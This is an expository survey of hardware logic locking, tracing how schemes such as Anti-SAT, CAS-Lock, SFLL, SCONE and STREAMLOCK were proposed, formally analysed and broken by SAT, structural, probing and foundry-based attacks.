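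Xu and Shakya also tried merging the lock with the function it protects. They rewrote circuits as binary decision diagrams, graphs that branch on one input at a time, and added the key as further branches. This left no separate lock to remove, but the size of the locked diagram almost always grew exponentially with the key length. In *ObfusLock*, Li, Zhao and colleagues write that existing methods could achieve at most two of effective locking, concealment and efficiency.

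### Raising the error rate

Other designers tried to make wrong keys produce errors more often. In *Strong Anti-SAT*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, a team that included both inventors of Anti-SAT, acknowledged that many locks built to resist the SAT attack caused too few errors.

Shamsi and colleagues proposed replacing some of the AND gates in the lock's tree with OR, NAND or XOR gates. Each replacement makes the tree output 1 on more inputs, so a designer can choose how many inputs a wrong key fails on. If a wrong key fails on X inputs, one query can exclude up to X wrong keys, and the guaranteed minimum number of queries falls to about 2^n/X.

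For a lock with 64 input bits, the first layer of the tree has 32 AND gates. Replacing all of them with OR gates raises X from 1 to 3^32, or about 1.9 × 10^15. A wrong key then still fails on only about one input in 10,000, but the guaranteed number of queries falls from 1.8 × 10^19 to about 10,000. Any increase in the error rate reduces the guaranteed number of queries by the same factor.

Zhou and Zhang avoided this trade-off by letting some wrong keys fail on far more inputs than others. In their generalised Anti-SAT, each input rules out at least one wrong key that no other input rules out, so the attacker still has to try all 2^n inputs to eliminate every wrong key. The other wrong keys can fail on many inputs, so the average error rate can be much higher.

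The drawback is that the bound depends on 2^n wrong keys that each fail on only one input, and any of them would be good enough for an attacker. These keys may be a tiny fraction of all the keys, so the attacker is unlikely to guess one and has to search for it.

In that search, any key that fits the oracle's answers to 10,000 random inputs is almost certainly right on at least 99% of all inputs, whatever the lock's design. A key that fails on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 99% chance of fitting the answer to a random input, so its chance of fitting the answers to 10,000 independently chosen inputs is below 10^−43. Even if a lock has 2^128 keys, the chance that any key this bad fits all the answers is less than one in 100,000.

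However, a processor that fails on 1% of inputs is useless. Reducing the error to one in a million in this way would take about 100 million answers, and each one adds another copy of the locked circuit to the solver's formula. A high average error rate therefore helps the designer, but the protection comes from the difficulty of solving that formula, which the 2^n bound does not measure.

### The all-zero key to CAS-Lock

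CAS-Lock, published in 2020, was also designed to require many queries and produce frequent errors. It keeps Anti-SAT's two opposite blocks but replaces the AND tree with a chain of alternating AND and OR gates. Zhou and Zhang regard it as a special case of their own scheme. CAS-Lock's designers supplied proofs, and in a comparison by Sengupta and colleagues it withstood five earlier attacks, including the bypass and removal attacks.

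As in Anti-SAT, the lock opened whenever the two halves of the key matched. The designers relied on the attacker not knowing which bit in one half corresponded to which bit in the other. But if the key is all 0s or all 1s, the halves match however the bits are paired, so an attacker could open the original version with either key, without a solver, an oracle or any analysis of the netlist. Sengupta and colleagues call this attack "trivial yet highly effective".

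The designers fixed the flaw by putting a random mix of XOR and XNOR gates at the key inputs. The two halves of a correct key then differed by a secret pattern R (K1 ⊕ K2 = R), so a key of all zeros no longer worked.

Sengupta and colleagues broke the repaired version as well. The two key bits in each pair connect to the same input signal, so an attacker can match them by following the wires. Once the pairs were known, the SAT attack found the key on all 15 test circuits, with a number of queries that grew only polynomially with the key's length. In a second method, they found the gate where all the key bits come together and fixed its output, which worked on 14 of the 15. They also broke 14 of 15 circuits protected by a stronger variant, mirrored CAS-Lock, without using an oracle. They traced the weakness to the design software, which optimises circuits for area, power and speed. CAS-Lock's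 designers had relied on this software to hide the lock, which it was not designed to do.

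## What "provably secure" meant for locked circuits

Removal attacks on SARLock and Anti-SAT worked because both locks left the original circuit intact. In 2017 a team led by Yasin, one of SARLock's designers, proposed a lock they described as provably secure. It leaves part of the circuit's function out of the chip and restores it only when the correct key is present. Within two years other researchers were recovering its keys from the netlist. Their attacks did not contradict the main theorem, which concerned attackers who query a chip.

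### A chip with a built-in error

*Provably-Secure Logic Locking* (Yasin, Sengupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called stripped-functionality logic locking, or SFLL. In its simplest version, the designer picks one secret input pattern and alters the circuit so that it gives the wrong output for that pattern. The chip also contains a restore unit, which compares the input with the key and flips the output when they match. The correct key is the secret pattern, so the flip corrects the built-in error.

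Suppose the lock has three bits and the secret pattern is 110.

| Input | Altered circuit alone | With key 110 (correct) | With key 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 010 | right | right | wrong |
| The other six | right | right | right |

An attacker who cuts out the restore unit gets the altered circuit, which is still wrong for 110. The SAT attack can take 2^k − 1 queries to find a k-bit key because, as with SARLock, a query normally rules out only one wrong key. A query on 110 rules out all the wrong keys at once, but the attacker does not know which input that is.

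Two extensions protect more patterns. In SFLL-HD the altered circuit is wrong for every pattern that differs from the key in exactly h positions. With key 110 and h = 1, those patterns are 010, 100 and 111. In SFLL-flex the designer lists the patterns to protect, and the chip stores them in a small protected memory.

Yasin and colleagues reported that locking increased area by 8%, power by 5% and delay by 0.5%. The increases in area and power were larger for small circuits. A 128-bit SFLL-HD lock added 28% to the area and 50% to the power of their five smaller test circuits, compared with 10% and 6% for the five larger ones.

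Unusually for this field, they also fabricated a chip, a microcontroller built around the ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor. They made it with and without the lock. The locked version was 1.6% larger, used 5.6% more power and was 5.4% slower. With a wrong key, the processor fell into an endless loop. The SAT attack did not finish within 48 hours.

But the test chip had two locks, because Yasin and colleagues had added a 128-bit lock of the older kind to cause frequent errors. They expected AppSAT to solve the older lock and leave only SFLL. AppSAT stopped after 46 hours without finding the SFLL key, and they counted this as a success for the defence. If the attack did solve the older lock, though, the attacker had a processor that would make errors on only two of the 2^128 patterns that the restore unit checks.

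### What the SFLL theorems cover

Yasin and colleagues call a lock λ-secure against the SAT attack if an attacker who makes q queries has at most about a q/2^λ chance of reconstructing the circuit. Their main theorem is that the simplest SFLL, with a k-bit key, is k-secure. The attacker succeeds by querying the secret pattern, which is one of 2^k possible patterns. Each query tries a new pattern, so q queries succeed with a probability of about q/2^k. For a 128-bit key and a billion queries, that probability is about 3 × 10^−30.

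The argument holds only if the attacker draws inputs without knowing anything about the protected pattern. Yasin and colleagues state in passing that "an attacker does not have any information about the protected cube". (A cube is an input pattern in which some bits may be left open.) But in their threat model, the attacker has the complete netlist and can even locate the restore unit. The proof does not rule out that the attacker could learn the protected pattern from the netlist.

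A second theorem establishes security against the 2012 attack that recovers key bits one at a time. All the key bits meet in the restore unit's comparator, so no input exposes a single bit on its own.

The third theorem, on removal attacks, gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, because it measures resistance by the number of input patterns for which the stripped circuit is wrong. That number can be very large even when errors are rare. One test circuit, with 128 protected cubes of 128 bits each, had 2^391 such patterns. But each cube covers only one input in 2^128, so the stripped circuit is wrong on one input in 2^121.

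The lock's security level against the SAT attack is also 121 bits. Protecting c cubes of k bits gives a level of k − log2 c, and the stripped circuit fails on a fraction c/2^k of inputs. That fraction equals 2^−(k − log2 c), so the level determines the failure rate. A designer who wants the stripped circuit to fail on one input in a thousand has to accept a level of about 10 bits, or roughly a thousand queries. Stripping the function is therefore subject to the same trade-off that limited SARLock and Anti-SAT.

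Yasin and colleagues knew of this trade-off and presented control over it as an advantage. Their best answer was SFLL-flex, because even a few errors can matter a great deal if the designer chooses the right inputs to protect. Their examples include the addresses that open a protected region of memory and the patterns that an intrusion detector looks for. A thief who needs the circuit to work on those inputs gains little from one that is correct only on the others.

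### Reading the key from the gates

The altered circuit has to give a wrong output for the secret pattern, so some of its gates must detect that pattern. Those gates would have to change if the designer chose a different key. Sirone and Subramanyan used this fact to build an attack called FALL, which they described in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*. Subramanyan had also co-written the SAT attack.

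Design software merges and rearranges gates, so the gate that recognises the secret pattern is unlabelled and hard to spot. FALL first finds the comparators in the restore unit, which pair key bits with circuit inputs. It then lists the gates that depend on exactly those inputs and on no key bits. One of them should be the recognising gate.

In the simplest SFLL, an attacker can work out the key from how the recognising gate responds to each input. If the secret pattern is 1001, the gate outputs 1 only when a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1. Raising a from 0 to 1 can switch the gate on but never off, so the first key bit is 1. Raising b can switch it off but never on, so the second key bit is 0. A SAT solver can check this for each input and so recover the whole key.

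When h is 1, the gate outputs 1 for the four patterns that are one bit away from the key: 0001, 1101, 1011 and 1000. The patterns 0001 and 1101 differ in their first two bits. Each has one wrong bit, which must be among those two, so their last two bits are correct and the key ends in 01. By the same reasoning, the key begins with 10, because 1011 and 1000 differ only in their last two bits. For larger h, the attack applies this reasoning to pairs of patterns that differ in 2h bits.

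FALL defeated 65 of 80 locked circuits (81%). For 58 of those 65, it produced a single candidate key, so the attacker didn't need a working chip. When several candidates remained, a modified SAT attack could test them against a working chip. The modified attack succeeded on every circuit that Sirone and Subramanyan examined and was orders of magnitude faster than searching for the key from scratch. They did not attack other versions of SFLL, such as SFLL-flex.

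The theorem about blind queries still holds. Someone who guesses a four-digit PIN at random has a one in 10,000 chance with each try, even if the owner has written the PIN on the back of the card. The theorem covers only how hard it is to find the pattern through blind queries, and FALL finds it another way, usually with zero queries.

Researchers continued to use "provably secure" in this narrow sense. *Hide & Seek* (Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu, 2022) explains that a lock is called provably secure if it resists attacks based on a chip's inputs and outputs, provided the attacker cannot probe the chip. The paper separately defines structural security as the difficulty of finding the key by examining the netlist.

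They then tested 14 schemes that were provably secure in the first sense, including SFLL-flex and Strong Anti-SAT. For nine of them, no earlier attack had recovered keys. Their two attacks found the correct key in all 30,000 locked circuits. The attacks normally used a working chip, but the netlist was enough when an academic design tool had produced the circuit. Sinanoglu had co-designed SFLL. The three suggest that designers run the attacks on new locks before trusting them.

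### Meerkat's proof

Another 2017 proof had the opposite gap. In *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication*, El Massad's team asked whether a netlist reveals anything to a foundry that has no working chip. EPIC's inventors had assumed it reveals nothing.

The team showed this by guessing a key, working out which function the circuit would then compute, and running the design software on that function. If the resulting circuit looks unlike the locked netlist, the guess is probably wrong. On one test circuit with a 64-bit key, this method got 47 bits right on average, compared with 32 for random guessing.

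Their remedy was a definition and a lock to meet it. Write f for the intended function, k* for its key, and f_k for the function that the locked netlist L computes under some other key k. The lock is secure if, for every k,

P[Lock(f, k*) = L] = P[Lock(f_k, k) = L].

The netlist is equally likely to have come from any of the functions it can compute, so it gives the foundry no reason to prefer one.

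Their lock, Meerkat, achieves this by working on a binary decision diagram before the design software turns it into gates. Once the order of the inputs is fixed and all redundancy is removed, each function has exactly one such diagram. A key bit sets the order of a node's two branches, and a wrong key produces another valid diagram of the same shape. Later optimisation cannot leak the key because the locked diagram contains no information about the key.

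The proof assumes that the attacker has no working chip, which is realistic for a first production run or for military chips that never go on sale. It gives no protection against the SAT attack once chips are available. It also assumes that the foundry knows nothing about what the chip is for. El Massad's team acknowledged that this matters. In their small example, one of the wrong keys makes the output always 0, and the foundry could rule that key out because nobody would pay to have such a circuit made. The diagrams can also become exponentially large.

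So Meerkat's proof covered the netlist without the oracle, while SFLL's covered the oracle without the netlist. The customary attacker has both.

### A definition that no lock could meet

Beerel and colleagues tried to say what a proof against that attacker should establish, and began with SFLL's own definition. SFLL's designers had stated it for "SAT attack" adversaries. Beerel and colleagues first wrote it in a general form, which they call attack resilience. For every attacker A with limited running time and every circuit C,

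Pr[C′ ≡ C, where (L, K) ← Lock(C) and C′ ← A^C(L)] ≤ q(λ)/2^λ.

The designer locks a circuit C, producing a locked circuit L and a key K. The attacker receives L, may query a working copy of C up to q(λ) times, and produces a circuit C′. The attacker wins if C′ gives the same output as C for every input. The scheme is secure if the attacker's chance of winning is at most q(λ)/2^λ.

No lock can satisfy this definition. An attacker can ignore L, make no queries and always submit the same circuit, such as an adder. Because the definition covers every circuit C, it includes the case where C is an adder, and in that case the attacker is certain to win without having learned anything. Cryptographers avoid this problem by fixing the attacker first and then making a random choice, so that the answer cannot be built into the attacker.

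Restricting the definition to SAT attackers does not fix it, because SFLL's designers never said what a SAT attacker is. The term could mean any efficient algorithm that can also call a perfect SAT solver, but that attacker would be stronger than the one cryptographers normally consider. It could also mean some weaker class of algorithm, but then the definition might exclude practical attacks. FALL calls a SAT solver repeatedly, so it refutes the security claim if the term is read loosely, but the claim does not cover it if the term is read strictly.

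Later definitions also had problems. Di Crescenzo and three of SFLL's designers published one under which a lock is secure if an attacker who can only query a chip does about as well as one who has the locked circuit. But the definition lets the query-only attacker depend on the circuit, so that attacker can have the answer built in. Beerel and colleagues point out that a "lock" then counts as secure even if the foundry receives the original circuit unchanged.

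A definition by Chhotaray and Shrimpton avoids the fixed-answer problem by drawing the circuit at random from a known class. It still counts an attack as successful only if the attacker recovers the whole function. Beerel and colleagues object that a thief may want only part of a circuit, and they prove that a lock can satisfy such definitions while exposing half of some circuits.

### Two definitions from cryptography

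Their own main definition, indistinguishable logic locking, takes the form of a game.

1. The attacker names two circuits, C0 and C1, that agree on whatever the lock openly reveals, such as their size.
2. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, locks it and gives the attacker the locked circuit without the key.
3. The attacker guesses which circuit it was.

The lock is secure if every attacker limited to a stated running time guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + δ, for some tiny δ. The coin adds the randomness that attack resilience lacked. The attacker also no longer has to recover the whole circuit, since any clue that distinguishes C0 from C1 is enough to win.

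Ordinary XOR locking fails this test badly if the design software makes no further changes to the circuit. The attacker can choose one circuit made of AND gates and another made of OR gates, then tell which one was locked by looking at the gates in the netlist.

The attacker in this game has no working chip, although the usual threat model provides one. The attacker knows both circuits, so a chip would let them tell the two apart with one well-chosen query, making the game pointless. Beerel and colleagues prove that a lock that passes this game also satisfies their second definition, in which the attacker does have a chip.

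That second definition uses simulation, and Masserova, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Locking - Connecting Theory and Practice*, independently proposed one much like it. Their version compares an attacker A, who has the locked circuit L and may query a chip, with a simulator S, who may query the chip equally often but never sees L. Both know some permitted facts about the original circuit, such as its number of gates. The lock is secure if every efficient attacker has a simulator whose results no efficient test can distinguish from the attacker's:

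A^C(L, permitted facts) ≈ S^C(permitted facts).

If this holds, the netlist is worthless to the attacker, because anything it helps to compute is just as easy to compute without it.

The two versions differ mainly in formal details. Masserova and colleagues let the simulator depend on the attacker and describe efficiency only in general terms. Beerel and colleagues require one simulator that works for all attackers, and they quantify running time, queries and the attacker's advantage, so a designer can see how much protection a particular lock gives.

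The game-based definition is stricter than the simulation definition. Suppose a lock reveals nothing to the foundry except the circuit's output when all inputs are 0. This leak is harmless under the simulation definition, since anyone with a chip could obtain that output. But it can let an attacker win the game by naming two circuits that differ on exactly that input. The simulation definition seems closer to what a designer needs for chips that will go on sale.

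Neither definition protects a function that an attacker can learn from queries alone. If a circuit computes the AND of two bits, an attacker can learn the function by querying all four inputs, however well the designer locks the circuit.

Both stronger definitions also hold when the designer locks only a sensitive block and leaves the rest of the chip open. Beerel and colleagues prove that earlier definitions do not guarantee this. The property matters in practice because satisfying the new definitions adds overhead.

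### A circuit that can become any other

A universal circuit takes two inputs, a program p and ordinary data x. For every circuit C with n inputs, m outputs and at most s gates, there is a program p that makes the universal circuit behave like C:

U(p, x) = C(x) for every x.

To lock C, the designer sends the foundry U and keeps p as the key.

The smallest example is a gate with two data inputs and four key bits. The key bits set the outputs for the inputs 11, 10, 01 and 00, in that order. The key 1000 makes it an AND gate, 1110 makes it an OR gate, and the 16 possible keys give all 16 functions of two bits. The foundry builds the same hardware for every key.

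The security proof is very short. The universal circuit depends only on n, m and s, so locking C0 and locking C1 produce the same netlist if the two circuits have the same dimensions. In the game of Beerel and colleagues, the attacker therefore receives a netlist that is independent of the coin flip and guesses correctly half the time. Unlimited computing power does not help, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. FALL could not extract the key from the netlist, because no gate depends on the key.

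The simulation proof by Masserova and colleagues is just as direct. The simulator has the three permitted numbers, so it can build the universal circuit itself and run the attacker on it.

Programmable gates are the cheap part. The wiring costs more, because any gate may need a signal from any other. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to build a universal circuit with on the order of s log s gates, and that no construction can do better by more than a constant factor. (Strictly, the number that counts is inputs plus gates.)

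Beerel and colleagues explain the logarithm with a counting argument. There are at least s^s circuits with s gates, so a key that can select any of them needs at least s log s bits. A circuit of about a million gates (2^20) therefore needs at least around 21 million key bits, while most published locks use about 128.

To shorten the key, Masserova and colleagues suggest encrypting the program with a standard cipher such as AES, building the encrypted program into the chip, and using only the cipher's key as the locking key. The chip then decrypts its own program. This design is no longer secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could break the cipher and recover the program.

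Some such assumption is unavoidable. Beerel and colleagues prove that any lock that passes their game with a key noticeably shorter than s log s bits would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist, but no one has proved it. Beerel and colleagues knew of no published practical scheme that relied on a cryptographic assumption, which gave them reason to doubt that the published practical schemes would pass.

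Companies already sell programmable blocks, called embedded FPGAs, that can sit inside an ordinary chip, and designers had proposed hiding sensitive logic in them. Such a block resembles a universal circuit, but Masserova and colleagues point out that a standard one probably isn't universal. Its wiring grows only in proportion to its size, which falls short of Valiant's bound, so some circuits of the right size will not fit. Anyone with the netlist can then rule those circuits out, and the proof no longer applies.

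The researchers designed layouts that accept every circuit of a given size. The simplest needs (n + s)^2 programmable cells for a circuit with n inputs and s gates. The test circuit c17, with five inputs and six gates, would need 121 cells, and a block with 10,000 gates would need more than 100 million. Wider wiring channels reduce the number of cells, and their layout used less energy than building Valiant's circuit directly, but they still describe the overhead as "non-trivial".

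The construction reveals the number of inputs, outputs and gates. Both proofs assume that the foundry, which may study the design, builds it faithfully, without adding a hidden circuit that later leaks the key. They also assume that the finished device prevents its owner from probing or altering it. These assumptions matter a great deal, because the key is now a complete description of the secret circuit, and researchers have read keys from physical chips. Beerel and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate problem, as cryptographers do when they prove a cipher secure without considering the power consumption of the machine that runs it.

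### SCONE's extra inputs

The older style of argument continued after these definitions. SCONE, published in 2025, builds on SFLL and adds m inputs to the original circuit's n. Each new input is the XOR of some of the original ones. The designers argued that a brute-force attacker would now face 2^(n+m) input patterns instead of 2^n. They included Rajendran, who had worked on SFLL, and Srivastava, one of the inventors of Anti-SAT.

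In July 2026, Saha, Nabeel and colleagues published a break of SCONE in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*. The security claim did not account for the fact that the original inputs completely determine the added ones. Suppose a circuit has three original inputs, x1, x2 and x3, and SCONE adds x1 XOR x2 and x2 XOR x3. The locked circuit has five inputs and so 32 conceivable patterns, but only eight can occur. If the original inputs are 110, for example, the added ones must be 01. In general, a circuit with n original inputs has only 2^n possible patterns, however many inputs the designer adds.

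SCONE comes in two versions. In one, the chip contains the encoder that computes the added inputs, so the attacker can find the encoder's output wires in the netlist. Because XOR is linear, n well-chosen test inputs and some routine algebra reveal which original inputs feed each added one. Saha and colleagues recovered the number of added inputs and the complete encoding for all 40 locked versions of ten test circuits. The slowest attack took a little over six hours. The attack on a Cortex-M0 processor with 400 added inputs took under four minutes.

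The attack recovers the encoding but not the locking key. It removes what SCONE added, so the attacker is left with the underlying SFLL-style lock.

In the other version, the encoding happens outside the chip, so the netlist does not contain it. Here Saha and colleagues claim only that the valid inputs have n independent dimensions, which they confirmed by sampling in ten of 16 settings. In the other six, they ran out of samples. With 16 added inputs, only one random pattern in 65,536 is valid, so a million tries yield about 15, far too few to measure the dimension. An attacker who does not know the encoding would have the same difficulty, but Saha and colleagues say that security should rest on the key alone, not on keeping the encoding secret.

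Two of SFLL's designers, Sinanoglu and Nabeel, co-wrote the break, so members of the original team were now on both sides.

Saha and colleagues also propose a repair that makes the encoding non-linear by adding the AND of two inputs to each XOR. They tested it on 14 circuits against their new attack and those SCONE's designers had considered, and none succeeded. They call the result secure against those attacks but concede that non-linearity "is not a complete proof". Their own analysis gives another reason for caution, which is that the original inputs still determine the added ones. The repaired encoding is harder to recover, but the number of valid patterns is still 2^n.

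## Attackers that the locking research left out

The attackers described so far never open a working chip or interfere with its manufacture. Most papers on logic locking adopted this threat model even though the main attacker they considered was the foundry, the factory that makes the chips. A foundry handles the masks, the stencils that carry the circuit's pattern onto the silicon, and it owns equipment for finding faults inside finished chips.

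Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) concluded that a dishonest foundry could defeat virtually every published lock, however well the lock resists the SAT attack. Their argument is theoretical. They attacked no chip themselves and relied on published evidence that each attack technique works.

### A key that is always in use

Designers usually assume that the locking key sits in memory that nobody can read. A locked chip malfunctions whenever the key is missing, so it copies the key from that memory into registers (small storage cells) and holds it there for as long as it runs. A chip that encrypts messages can instead fetch its key when needed and then clear the copy.

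Engels, Hoffmann and Paar point out that the locking key is easier to read than most secrets on a chip. The key stays the same until the power goes off, so an attacker doesn't need the precise timing required to probe a fast-changing signal. The foundry also has the layout, so it can follow the wires from the memory to the right registers.

In *The Key is Left under the Mat*, Rahman, Tajik and colleagues read locking keys from real hardware. They put two small locked circuits on an FPGA, a chip with programmable circuitry, and scanned the back of the chip with an infrared laser. Silicon is transparent to this light, and switching transistors alter the reflection, so the scans showed which registers held a 1. They recovered the full 32-bit key of the larger circuit, which had 596 gates.

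The researchers did not need the layout to find the key registers. Those registers hold the same values whatever the input, so the researchers compared scans for two input patterns and looked for registers that had not changed. They estimated that an attacker could rent the microscope and its operator for about $300 an hour and finish within eight working days, for less than $20,000 in total.

The test was much easier than an attack on a commercial processor. The circuits were tiny, the back of the chip was already exposed, and the researchers had first studied how this FPGA stores bits. An attacker without the layout might recover the key bits but not their order. The measurement requires repeated restarts, so a designer could make the chip erase its key after too many of them. However, Rahman and colleagues note that a foundry could find the restart counter and remove it.

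An attacker may not need to read the whole key. *CLAP Attack* describes an attack that combined probing with a SAT solver on test circuits locked with four schemes. Probing determined 60.6% of the key bits and narrowed down another 10.3%, and the solver found the rest in under 30 minutes. Partial readings also weaken the query bounds in the earlier proofs. If an attacker reads 39 bits of a 64-bit SARLock key, the maximum number of queries the SAT attack can need falls from 1.8 × 10^19 to about 34 million.

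### Changing the masks

In EPIC's activation step, the designer encrypts and signs a separate unlocking message for each chip. This gives some protection even after the locking key leaks, because an attacker with the key can recover the design but cannot activate surplus chips. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar complain that papers on attacks rarely make this distinction. They separate three goals: unlocking ordinary chips, manufacturing altered chips that unlock, and obtaining an unlocked netlist.

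They argue that a small change to the masks would defeat EPIC's activation step. Each chip creates its own encryption keys from a random source. If the foundry cuts the wire from that source and connects it to a fixed voltage, every later chip creates the same keys. The designer's message for one of these chips then unlocks them all. The foundry could instead make the signature check accept any signature, then forge its own messages using a locking key it had read by probing.

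Foundries already repair defects in masks, and a repair costs much less than a new set of masks. A dishonest foundry could finish the genuine order first, so the designer would never receive an altered chip. No one altered a mask to test this argument, so it has less support than the claim that attackers can read keys.

### A lock that exposed a secret

Some attackers want a user's secrets, not the chip's design, and a lock can help them. An example is MiG-V, a processor that HENSOLDT Cyber (2020) announced for security applications. Its lock, which has a 1,024-bit key, was meant to make the design hard to understand so that a foundry could not add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit.

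In *Exploiting the Lock*, Reimann, Madhukumar Variyar and colleagues (2024) changed each of the 1,024 bits in turn and ran four cryptographic programs. In 64% of cases the processor would not connect or printed nothing. In 28% they saw no difference in any program, and in the remaining 8% at least one program's output changed.

One of those changes exposed an entire encryption key. It made the processor mix up two instructions, AND and OR, which the cipher ChaCha uses to scramble its key. Part of the scrambling then produced only zeros, and when the message was also all zeros, the key appeared in the output.

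To exploit this, an attacker has to change the locking key inside the chip. The evaluation board allows that, but a secured product should not. Reimann and colleagues therefore built a Trojan that swaps the key in a running processor and tested it in an FPGA version of MiG-V. The Trojan increased the number of logic and storage cells in use by less than 1%. The circuits that load the key have to work before the chip is unlocked, so the lock cannot hide them from a foundry that wants to insert a Trojan there.

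### With and without an oracle

The literature distinguishes two kinds of attackers among those who never open a chip. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) defines an oracle-less attacker as one who has only the locked netlist, and an oracle-guided attacker as one who also has a working chip. A foundry is oracle-less until the first chips go on sale.

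An oracle-guided attacker is at least as strong as an oracle-less one, since they can ignore the chip, so a lock that no oracle-guided attacker could break would be safe from both. But when designers said a lock resisted oracle-guided attacks, they usually meant only the SAT attack and its relatives. FALL had often broken SFLL using the netlist alone. *GNNUnlock* (2020), which presents an attack on such locks, calls oracle-less attacks the more realistic threat.

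Other designers focused on attackers without an oracle. They replaced XOR gates with switches that choose between a true wire and a false one, so that an attacker cannot infer the key bit from the type of gate. Karn and colleagues note that these schemes are not meant to resist an attacker with an oracle. Some also failed against attackers without one. MuxLink, a machine-learning attack, predicted the true wires with up to 100% accuracy.

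New schemes still tend to address one kind of attacker. *K-Gate Lock* (Lopez, 2025) applies several keys at different times during operation and claims security against oracle-guided attacks. STREAMLOCK, published in 2026, masks a circuit's outputs with bits from a stream cipher. The mask changes every clock cycle, whereas the SAT attack assumes that the circuit's function stays fixed.

In October 2026, four of STREAMLOCK's five designers showed that an attacker with the netlist can ignore the cipher. In *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), they read the signals just before the mask and found no errors in 432 tests across three circuits.

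Tambe and colleagues then moved the masks to wires inside the circuit. On the largest circuit, a solver given the netlist and the correct values of the masked wires found the 128-bit key in 1.3 seconds. When the masks used at most seven different cipher bits per cycle, the solver did not find the key within 60 seconds, but that is a very short test. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker who knows which wires carry masks from recovering the original function exactly, and they concede that rerunning their selection method would easily find those wires.

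### Combining locks

An obvious response is compound locking, which puts two locks in the same chip, one against oracle-less attackers and one against oracle-guided attackers. It works only if the attacker cannot separate the locks. Karn and colleagues cite RESAA, a 2025 attack that separates them and then breaks each with a method suited to it. AppSAT had exploited the same weakness in two-layer locks in 2017.

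Adding a strong cipher does not prevent this. Aksoy and colleagues examined an earlier lock that contains a complete AES circuit. The locking key goes into the cipher, whose outputs control XOR gates in the original design, so finding the key seems to require breaking AES. However, the cipher's other input is fixed, so its outputs never change under the correct key.

An attacker can therefore look for wires that depend only on key bits, cut the cipher off there and treat each cut wire as an unknown constant. This leaves an ordinary XOR lock, which the SAT attack solves, so the attacker recovers the design without learning the AES key. The AES lock's designers, like CAS-Lock's, had relied on design software for concealment.

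Aksoy and colleagues propose a compound lock that replaces the XOR gates with an SFLL-style lock, uses a smaller cipher and hides the connections with look-up tables. They report that it withstood their new attacks and the established ones they tried. Earlier compound locks were also considered secure because they had withstood the attacks tried on them.

### Encrypted logic without an oracle

The December 2025 proposal by Karn and colleagues to encrypt the logic itself has so far been tested only against oracle-less attacks, and it did well against them. A neural network that identifies the function of parts of a circuit scored 72% on unprotected circuits and 26% on encrypted ones. Attempts to predict the key bits mostly did no better than guessing, though accuracy reached about 70% on some larger circuits in a test that deliberately gave the attacker separate access to the scrambled circuit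 and the circuit that corrects it.

Karn and colleagues argue that designers should prioritize attackers who need the fewest resources, and they leave oracle-guided attacks to future work. That is a reasonable order for testing, but once a chip is on sale, anyone can buy one and use it as an oracle.

Their equations suggest that an oracle would make a large difference. Each output of the finished chip is the XOR of two signals, one from the scrambled circuit and one from the correction circuit. Each output also has two key bits, and each bit controls whether one of the signals is inverted. If one bit is wrong, the output is inverted, but if both are wrong, the inversions cancel. So under any key, each output is either correct for every input or inverted for every input.

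An attacker can learn which outputs are inverted by querying a working chip once. The test circuit c7552 has a 214-bit key, two bits for each of its 107 outputs. An attacker could load any key, compare the 107 output bits with the working chip's for the same input, and change one key bit for each output that differed. This would give a working key after one query, without a SAT solver. The attack follows from the published construction, though Karn and colleagues did not test it.

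They do suggest a way to keep an oracle from some attackers. One supplier could make the scrambled circuit and another the correction circuit, and a third party would join the two. Neither supplier would have a complete working chip, at least until the product went on sale.

### What a breakable lock is worth

A lock can be useful even if someone with enough money and equipment can break it. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar accept that locking stops most attackers, such as a single dishonest employee. They also say it can work well when an honest foundry makes a secret military chip and an outsider intercepts the layout, because the outsider has no chip to query or probe.

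The largest foundries also have a strong reason not to cheat, since a firm caught copying one customer's design could lose its other customers. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar accept this argument but note that the many smaller foundries that make prototypes and low-volume chips have less to lose.

How well a lock deters attackers also depends on how many chips one break unlocks. A $20,000 probing job would deter someone who wants a few chips, but a firm planning to copy a successful product could spread the cost over every copy, because chips of the same design share a locking key. Per-chip activation helps because a foundry that has the key must also alter the masks.

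There is little public evidence that logic locking is used commercially. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in their 2019 survey that industry was adopting it, and Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik attacked techniques they call "industry-adopted" in *INSIGHT* (2024). The clearest example of a product is MiG-V, which Reimann and colleagues describe as the first logic-locked processor of its type on the market. Global Security Mag's *Silex Insight's TRNG selected for MiG-V from HENSOLDT Cyber* gave the processor's shipping date as the end of June 2021. MiG-V's core comes from an open-source design, which fits with a lock meant to prevent sabotage more than copying.

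The SFLL test chip was a demonstration, and in NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017), the laboratory claimed that nobody could reverse-engineer it and invited attackers to try. GlobalFoundries manufactured the chip and helped sponsor the project, so at least one large foundry was willing to pay for research into protection from foundries.

Government support has been broader. DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon programme (AISS) aimed to build security into chips automatically. AIwire's *DARPA Moves to Secure Chip Designs* (2020) reported that the design-software company Synopsys and the defence contractor Northrop Grumman would lead its two teams. The programme's manager, Serge Leef, said in EE World Online's *DARPA seeks to make scalable on chip security pervasive* that securing a design doubled the six to nine months it normally took, and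 that most chips remained largely unprotected.

DARPA's *AISS* page lists reverse engineering and supply-chain attacks among the threats the programme targets but does not mention logic locking. A project page, *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, describes a proof-of-concept system that combined logic locking with watermarks and with circuits that identify a chip by its manufacturing variations. This shows that engineers could fit locking into a larger security design, but not that chip companies later used it.

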